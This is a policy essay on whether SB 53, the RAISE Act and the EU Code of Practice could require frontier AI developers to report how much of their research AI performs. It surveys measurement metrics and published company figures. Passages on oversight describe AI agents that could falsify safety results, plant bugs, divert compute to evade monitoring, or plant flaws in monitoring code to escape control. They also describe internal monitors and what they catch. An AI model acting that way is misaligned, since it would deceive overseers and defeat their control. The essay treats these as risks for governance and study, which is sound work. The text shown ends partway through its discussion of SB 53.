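# Could frontier AI transparency laws require figures on AI-performed research?

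## The question, and what transparency laws require

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish information about those models' risks or file it with a government office. The three leading instruments are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each covers some of what a company does with its own models before it sells them, or if it never sells them. None appears to require a company to state how much of its research is now done by AI systems. The question is whether any of the three could come to require that figure, and by what legal step.

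### What AI-performed research looks like

Developing AI models takes ideas, code, experiments and analysis. AI systems inside the companies that build them now do some of each, and that work is AI-performed research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work roughly by job. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. In mid-2025, AI systems helped mostly with the engineering.

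They have since moved into the other half. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company gave an open problem in AI safety to a team of AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out long chains of actions on their own. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising machines more capable than they are. The Decoder reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each got a workspace, access to a shared forum and a server that scored results, and a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings with each other and tried again.

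The scale ran from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

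AI performed nearly all of that project if we count hours, but almost none if we count decisions about what was worth studying. An AI research share is a figure for the part of a developer's research that AI systems do. It always depends on the denominator, the total it is measured against, which could be code changes, research tasks, staff hours or spending. Anthropic could therefore report both that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026 and that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) relayed the second figure in September.

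### Why a government might want the figure

One worry is that AI progress may compound if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The limiting case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human contribution. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But faster research leaves governments less time to prepare for, say, a model that makes cyberattacks much easier. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this adaptation lag.

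The other worry, which holds even if progress never speeds up, is that people see less of the work when agents do most of it. Clymer and colleagues write that agents with goals their makers did not intend could falsify the results of safety experiments, plant bugs in code, or use computing power meant for experiments to get around the company's monitoring. Staff would catch some of this by reading carefully, but they can read only so much, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

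Clymer and colleagues also tried to define when AI agents do "most" of a laboratory's research and engineering. Under their definition, agents do most of the work if the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The definition is sensible but hard to report against, since no company will run the experiment. For day-to-day tracking, they suggest cruder signs, such as the volume of code that agents write unaided, the length of the tasks agents can finish, and the opinions of technical staff.

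Both worries would matter less if outsiders could watch what happens inside AI companies, but mostly they cannot. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never leave. The Georgetown workshop found that researchers at the leading companies often begin using new models before the public gets them. Its participants differed widely on how likely a runaway acceleration of AI research is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. Toner and colleagues add that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside the company. According to Clymer and colleagues, the British and American government institutes that test AI models had no way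 to track models in internal use in April 2025. Companies have since given some access voluntarily. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

It is less clear how much a government could learn from a single percentage. Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation could go. In one, AI does a growing share of the research and each gain helps produce the next, so capabilities explode. In another, the share grows just as steadily but returns diminish and capabilities level off, so a rising percentage would not distinguish between the two. In a third, AI takes over coding and running experiments, but some other task, perhaps devising whole research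 programmes, limits overall progress. In a fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. The workshop concluded that better data was worth having, though it might not settle which scenario is right because supporters of each can explain away evidence against it.

The share of research done by AI is therefore probably better evidence about oversight than about speed, but even on oversight it needs to be read with other evidence. Two laboratories where AI writes nearly everything could report the same share, even if experts check every change at one and nobody checks at the other. Charnock and colleagues list a related figure among their four most important disclosures: the proportion of changes to the systems that train frontier models which a human expert reviews.

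Outsiders can draw limited inferences from published figures. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and, using standard economic models, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. A month later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. The two statements may be compatible, since one person's output and the pace of a whole research effort are different quantities, but a count of lines of code cannot settle whether they are.

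Companies already publish some of these numbers, but Toner and colleagues argue that voluntary releases are patchy and that companies have some reason to choose what they share with investors in mind. A company that picks its own denominator can also change it, or stop publishing. A legal duty would therefore be useful mainly for making figures comparable across companies and over time. However, workshop participants with government experience valued the informal sharing that already happens, and their report warns that a strict mandate could leave company lawyers to decide what to share and fix in law a measure that soon goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues add that a company that sees a rival shift computing power into automated research may feel compelled to do the same.

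### Why rules triggered by release miss internal use

Much product regulation takes effect when a product is sold, after it has been finished and tested. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that AI rules are based on this sequence, but that internal use does not follow it. A model that helps design its successor is in use while it is still under development.

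Part of the problem is wording. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules therefore would not cover a model used only inside the company. The EU's AI Act is ambiguous about internal use because it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, yet its definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's "own use". Toner and colleagues also point out that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

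Timing is a separate problem. Each new version of a released product gives regulators a natural point at which to review it, but an internal system can change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable, though no single change was large enough to count as material under the developer's own criteria. Charnock and colleagues observe a related gap in reports that accompany a release, which can cover how AI helped to build the released model but leave out the research that continues between releases.

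A regulator can learn about a released model from the customers, academics, journalists and competitors who test it. It has no such help with an internal model, so even if it can demand documents, it still has to work out which ones to ask for. Yet internal models may have fewer safeguards and more power. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use versions internally that comply with any request, and that internal systems can receive permission to change code or launch training runs.

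Researchers define "internal use" differently. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, use "internal deployment" to mean that a system is available only within the company that made it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately include models that the company also sells, provided they do sensitive work inside it. The wider definition is the right one for measuring AI-performed research. Claude keeps writing Anthropic's code after customers get access to it, so a figure limited to unreleased models would drop at every launch even though the work continued.

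### The three instruments

SB 53, a California statute, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the California text. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the California law, it is binding and places its main duties on large frontier developers.

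The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A company can sign it to show that it meets binding duties that have applied under the AI Act since August 2, 2025. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission has been able to fine providers under the Act since August 2026.

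### Four kinds of duty

For this question, it helps to separate transparency into four duties, though people often speak of it as one thing. A company can fulfil three of them completely and never disclose what share of its research AI performs.

A developer meets a duty to describe its approach by writing a policy document. Under the two state laws, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident of a listed kind causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A framework may explain how the company watches for excessive automation, but it doesn't have to report how much automation there is.

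A developer that must report a risk assessment is reporting its judgement about danger. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models, every quarter by default, and New York's law contains a similar duty. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office a Model Report on each model's systemic risks. The share of research done by AI could appear in either document as evidence. But a developer that considers the risk low can explain why without giving that figure. Kwon and Casper also stress that the state laws require summaries, not the underlying data.

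A duty to report incidents applies only when something goes wrong, so a laboratory that had no accidents could increase the share of its research done by AI from 10% to 90% without having to file an incident report.

A duty to report a quantity at regular intervals works differently from all of these. A factory that must declare how many pounds of a listed chemical it released each year has to do so in good years and bad, whether or not it thinks the release was harmful, and using a definition that someone else wrote. The share of research performed by AI is a quantity of this type, and it becomes useful when developers report the same measure every quarter.

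Existing instruments contain parts of a duty to report figures on AI-performed research. The state laws require developers to file information about internal use at regular intervals. The EU Code requires a Model Report to describe how the model has been used to develop other models, but the report is due when a model goes to market. Charnock and colleagues, who want reports at least every 90 days, find that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal models. Toner and colleagues similarly write that the two measures "do little" to reveal how far research automation has gone.

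A required figure would still need to be verified. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm what a report contains without access to the company's systems, and that a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because filings leave a written record that regulators can later use against the company. That seems optimistic for a loosely worded summary, but it is more plausible for a figure with a fixed definition, which an auditor could recompute from the company's logs.

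### Three routes to a required figure

A law can come to require a new figure if its existing text is read to cover that figure, if an agency or code-drafting body adds the requirement, or if the legislature amends the law.

The easiest way to require figures on AI-performed research is to interpret existing law, because it needs no new legislation. A regulator or court would have to conclude that an existing duty already calls for them. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use as well as public or commercial release. That argument has since lost its force in California and New York, the two states that matter most here, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Both laws cover internal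 use in separate clauses, so any argument that they already require a figure on AI-performed research has to start from those clauses. Kwon and Casper note a further obstacle, which is that the duty to review risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally" leaves "extensively" undefined.

An agency can fill such gaps with guidance, which explains how it understands a duty, or with regulations, which can bind companies if the legislature has delegated the power to make them. More modestly, it could issue a form or template with a box for the figure. In Europe, revising the Code would similarly change what signatories undertake without amending the AI Act. This route suits a measure that will soon become outdated. If the share of code written by AI stops being informative once AI writes all the code, an agency can replace that measure sooner than a parliament can. But an agency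 has only the powers that the statute gives it, and a company can challenge a rule that exceeds them.

Amending the laws would avoid the argument over what their current words mean. A legislature can specify the quantity to be reported, its denominator, how often it must be reported and who receives it, subject to constitutional limits and, in the American states, to federal law. Amendment is also the slowest route, and the workshop's warning about outdated requirements applies to it most. A statute could reduce that danger by creating the duty to report and letting an agency choose the measure.

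## Ways to measure AI's share of research, and the figures companies publish

A legislature or agency that wants a figure for AI-performed research first has to decide what companies should count. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 code changes in a month, and AI writes 9,200 of them. Its staff and AI agents also work on 400 research tasks. AI leads 100 of these, meaning it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The laboratory also makes 50 decisions about large experiments, such as which to run and which to stop, and AI makes two of them.

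In this invented month, AI accounts for 92% of code changes, 25% of tasks and 4% of decisions. Pooling all 10,450 items gives 89%, but only because code changes far outnumber the other items.

Suppose a law requires developers to report "the share of research performed by AI" without saying how to measure it. This laboratory could truthfully report 92% to investors and 4% to a regulator. If it filed the 92% figure and a rival with the same mix of work filed the 25% figure, a reader would conclude that the first company had automated nearly four times as much as the second.

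Comparisons over time are unreliable too. If agents start submitting their work in changes half the size, the 9,200 changes become 18,400 and AI's share rises to 96%, though AI is doing no more work than before. If AI went from making two of the 50 decisions to making 20, that would matter a great deal, but the code figure would not change.

### Fourteen candidate metrics

The most detailed list of metrics is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It proposes 14 metrics in four categories: experimental metrics, which come from testing AI systems; survey metrics, which come from asking staff; operational metrics, which track research as it happens; and organisational metrics, which cover staffing, spending and permissions. Besides AI's share of research, the metrics are meant to show how fast AI is advancing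 and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Metric | What a company would report | Data it needs | Does it yield a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experimental** | | | |
| 1. AI research evaluations | Scores on tests of research tasks | Test suites and computing time | No |
| 2. Human–AI comparison trials | Performance gaps between AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Recruited experts and matched tasks | No |
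| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI system under orders to sabotage research | A sealed-off copy of the research environment | Yes, of sabotage attempts |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | How models behave in tests for sabotage, cheating and similar conduct | Realistic test settings | Not of research |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Results from models of several sizes | No |
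| **Survey** | | | |
| 6. Staff views | Self-reported speed-ups and hours saved | Regular surveys | No |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in each major decision | A list of such decisions and a form for each | It could, of decisions |
| **Operational** | | | |
| 8. Researcher time | Percentage of time spent on each activity | Time-tracking software | Yes, of staff time |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Proportion of AI outputs with defects | Labels on AI output and review records | Yes, of AI outputs |
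| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | Monitoring of agents at work | No |
| **Organisational** | | | |
| 11. Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | Personnel records | No |
| 12. Compute distribution | Computing power used for each activity | A system for classifying computing jobs | Yes, of computing power |
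| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Accounts | Yes, of spending |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Permissions from every team | No |

None of the fourteen metrics is the percentage of research that AI performs, though several give a related share. The list also leaves out the share of code written by AI, which is the figure companies quote most readily.

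Capital share is the easiest measure to calculate. A company that spent $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing would report 80%. A rising share could mean that AI is taking over work from people, but it could also mean that chips became more expensive or that the company began an unusually large training run, so on its own it is weak evidence of automation. Compute distribution is more informative because agents use computing power whenever they work. If a company devotes a growing share of its computing to running models internally, its agents are probably doing more.

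Software would measure how researchers spend their time by monitoring their screens and sorting what they do into activities such as debugging code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. But because the measure counts only human time at a screen, it would miss the work agents do unattended and the thinking researchers do elsewhere.

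The survey of high-stakes decisions is the measure closest to the 4% figure in the invented month. Whenever staff approved a training run, for example, they would record on a short form whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This is better than asking whether AI "made" the decision, because hardly any company would admit that it had. The paper warns that researchers may still understate AI's role to protect their reputations. It also rates the answers as highly sensitive because they could reveal a company's strategy.

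Test scores can be mistaken for shares of research done by AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This does not mean that Claude makes 64% of such decisions at Anthropic, since a company might have a model with excellent judgement and still have people choose every experiment.

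Headcount can mislead in the other direction. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. A laboratory could therefore hire more researchers while AI took over most of the tasks researchers used to do.

The paper recommends that companies start with what is easy to collect. It suggests headcount, compute distribution and capital share for tracking the extent of automation, and the decision survey, researcher time and permission lists for tracking oversight. It also recommends that companies compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research, which they could do with evaluations and staff surveys.

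They ask governments to set up confidential reporting systems, possibly with results only for the industry as a whole. They think the best candidates for such reporting are high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but confidential figures for each company seem the better option because totals would hide a laboratory that had gone much further than the rest in automating research, the one a regulator would most want to find.

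### A standard list of research tasks

A share of tasks, like the 25% above, is only as useful as the list of tasks it is based on. Economists who study automation in the United States use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

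In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposed a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the results. The "run" category, for example, includes monitoring, which means watching training runs in progress, catching problems and getting the runs back on course.

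Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5, which no task reached, means little or no human involvement. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Epoch AI put writing code, generating training data and launching runs at level 4, but choosing what to work on and allocating computing power at level 1.

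A list like this would give every company the same denominator and show which parts of the work AI does. Two laboratories could each report that AI leads a quarter of their tasks, even though it writes code in one and chooses the experiments in the other. Epoch AI suggests using the list to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, or to sort a company's records of AI use. Either would be more informative than one rating for the whole job.

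The list would not determine how much each task should count. If AI led 31 of 62 tasks, a simple count would give 50%, whether those tasks took up a tenth of the staff's time or nine-tenths. The share also depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI deliberately split tasks that depend on "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, into finer pieces because people disagree about when AI will be able to do them. That makes sense for forecasting, but in a simple count it gives more weight to the work that AI does least, which lowers the share.

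Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and asks for corrections. It also says that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. AI agents may never need to write a memo summarising their findings if they have other ways to share them. A fixed list would then include tasks that no longer mattered, so someone would have to keep revising it.

### Anthropic's figures

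Anthropic has published the most figures. The share of its code written by Claude rose from more than 80% in May 2026 to more than 90% in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing also reports that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line.

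In a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a broader estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Claude then used Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of each task AI had done in a given month. The 26% is the share of the work rated level 4.

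Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and the staff gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. By this test, Claude is at least as consistent with the staff as the staff are with each other, which eases the obvious worry about a model rating its own work.

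The more serious problem is that an error of one level can change the headline figure a lot. That figure counts tasks that AI "leads" but not those on which it "collaborates", so agreement to within one level is not very reassuring. Including collaboration would put AI's share in August above 90%, while counting only full automation would put it at zero. The denominator is the same in all three cases, so a law would have to define what counts as AI doing the work as well as the total to measure it against.

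A threshold can also make a change look more sudden than it was. The monthly figures from March to August were 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. The jump from April to May may reflect a real change in how Anthropic worked, or it may have happened because many tasks were already near the top of level 3 and crossed the threshold at about the same time. The average rating across all tasks, published alongside the share, would help distinguish these explanations.

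Counting hours gives a different share. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That would put AI's share of all hours at about 86%, in the same month that Claude led 26% of research and development. The comparison is rough because the hours include sales and legal work as well as research, and an hour of an agent's work may not equal an hour of a person's.

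The hours are relevant to oversight, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can achieve. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

Globaia relays more figures on that monitoring from Anthropic's September post. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time worked on research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These figures are more useful than the 26% for judging the risk of unsupervised research, but they don't include how many problems both monitors missed.

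The post also contains a version of Chan and colleagues' compute distribution. In one week of July, 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, as did 12% of the computing used by AI doing research. These figures cover too short a period to show a trend, and the true safety shares are probably somewhat higher because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work.

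### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's October figure seems to contradict Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The two companies may be much alike. In the invented month, people wrote 800 of the 10,000 code changes. Suppose they also steered 8,000 of the 9,200 that AI wrote. The laboratory could then report, like Anthropic, that AI wrote over 90% of its code, or, like Google DeepMind, that 88% of the changes needed a human. The first figure measures AI authorship, while the second measures human involvement. A regulator worried about oversight would learn more from the remaining 12% of changes, which went through without a person steering or contributing.

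OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents, but no overall figure for AI's share of its research. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Researchers here include everyone in the research organisation, even people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

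OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, the total for agents was below the total for people. The ratio puts agents at about 76% of all working time, but OpenAI defines a workday as eight hours, so a single agent running day and night would contribute three workdays every day. One such agent for each researcher would account for nearly the whole ratio. The ratio is also hard to compare with Anthropic's six to one, which covers employees outside research but includes only agents that work interactively.

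OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. These figures show how the agents' output is divided among types of work, but they leave out the work people do. AI could use only 2% of its tokens for planning and still do half of a laboratory's planning, because plans take fewer tokens than code.

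Two companies took up Epoch AI's proposal within three months, but their results still cannot be compared because they applied it differently. Anthropic used the rating scale with its own list of tasks, while OpenAI used the categories to sort tokens.

OpenAI's best evidence on human involvement comes from individual tasks. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure may be the closest published counterpart to Google DeepMind's 88%, though it covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine.

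The same post describes changes that no percentage would capture. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main technical support channels, apparently because they now ask an agent first.

### Whether research went faster

All these figures describe who does the work, not whether it goes faster, which is what a government worried about runaway progress would most want to know. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably will not keep up with its measures of code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown considerably.

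Estimates of research speed based on the amount of code depend heavily on assumptions. Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time before AI. His simplest model, a standard formula from economics, raises the growth in code to the power of that fraction. Eight to the power of one half is 2.83, so a researcher's output would have nearly tripled. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

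Applying the same formula to the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's filing gives a factor of 6.7. That is hard to believe, and most likely much of the new code is less valuable than the old. In an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

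AI also changes which work people choose to do. A researcher may ask an agent for an interactive chart that nobody would have spent days building by hand. The chart raises AI's share of the work, but it hasn't saved the researcher days. For this reason, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure of acceleration. That seems right for acceleration, but the objection matters less for oversight, because somebody still has to check the extra work if it affects a model.

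Asking researchers directly has not solved the problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and respondents thought AI made their tasks about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier studies had shown that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

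Controlled experiments would be better in principle, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the effect. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

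A regulator could not infer the pace of research from even a reliable productivity figure, let alone from a share of code, because experts disagree about how much productivity must rise to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff were about four times as productive with its Mythos model, but that doubling progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough.

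One alternative is to measure how quickly models improve, but it is then difficult to identify the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method of that kind can speed up progress whether people or AI systems invent it.

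METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to connect the two. According to Globaia's summary, METR's researchers spent August to October studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewing staff and examining scores for unreleased models. Benchmark scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. With other companies' models included, the rise was only 1.4 times as fast after that date as before it.

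Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From these estimates, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's view in August, as reported by Benzinga, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

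Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of the production code there too. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the laboratory credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Its view may have changed since. In November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

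Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion either. METR could share its main findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence. A regulator might therefore have to rely on judgement even if it had the same documents, and would know far less than METR did if it had only a percentage.

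## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) already requires each large frontier developer to send the state a document about its internal use of models, by default every three months (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(d)). This document is the obvious place in the law for a figure on AI's share of research, because it covers what models do inside the company and a government office receives it regularly. But the developer chooses what goes into it, and no agency has a stated power to prescribe the contents.

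### What developers must write down

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics that a frontier AI framework must cover, and two of them concern internal use. Under (a)(4), the developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), it must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

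A developer could use a figure in either place. For example, it might decide that it uses a model "extensively" once the model leads a tenth of its research tasks, which would give an undefined word a meaning an auditor could check. It could instead define extensive use by the number of employees with access, without measuring research. Either framework would satisfy subdivision (a), which only requires covering the topic.

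Under subdivision (c), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deployment means giving a third party access, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report. The required contents are modest, and include the languages the model supports, its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments and their results. Developers don't have to report how much of the model was built by AI, though the statute encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

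Subdivision (d) requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from internal use of its own frontier models. The developer must send one every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If a company filed only once a year, the state might not learn of a similar rise until it had ended.

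Section 22757.13 keeps these summaries confidential. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Section 22757.12(f) lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but only from documents they publish. A company that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These duties do not apply when it leaves a figure out of a confidential summary.

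Subdivision (e) bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Suppose the invented laboratory, where AI wrote 92% of code changes but made 4% of the decisions about large experiments, told the state that its risk was low because AI did only 4% of its research. The attorney general could call that misleading. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and with no official denominator for the percentage, the company might well win. The state can therefore challenge some figures that companies volunteer as evidence about risk, but it cannot use this clause to require companies to provide them.

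Under section 22757.15, a large developer that fails to send a "compliant document", or that breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If each missing quarterly summary counted as one violation, a company that never filed would owe at most $4 million a year, less than 1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. To penalise a company for omitting a figure, the attorney general would have to show that a summary without it was not compliant.

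### Does "any assessment" include a figure?

"Any assessment" seems to mean that a developer must summarise all of its assessments, not only the most reassuring one. However, the clause does not by itself require a developer to carry out an assessment.

The framework partly fills that gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law, treats assessing the risk from internal use as compulsory. The statute is slightly weaker, since it requires a developer to describe its approach to these assessments and then follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a company might have no assessments to summarise.

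The assessment must also concern catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model acting without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model evades the control of its developer or user. Automating research is not one of them, so it is relevant to the assessment only if it makes one of these incidents more likely.

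AI-performed research could weaken oversight. If agents write most of the code for a company's monitoring system and people read little of it, a model could plant a flaw that later helps it escape control. A developer assessing that risk would want to know how much of the code AI writes and how much people review. Because (a)(10) mentions models that circumvent oversight, a framework that ignored this possibility would look incomplete.

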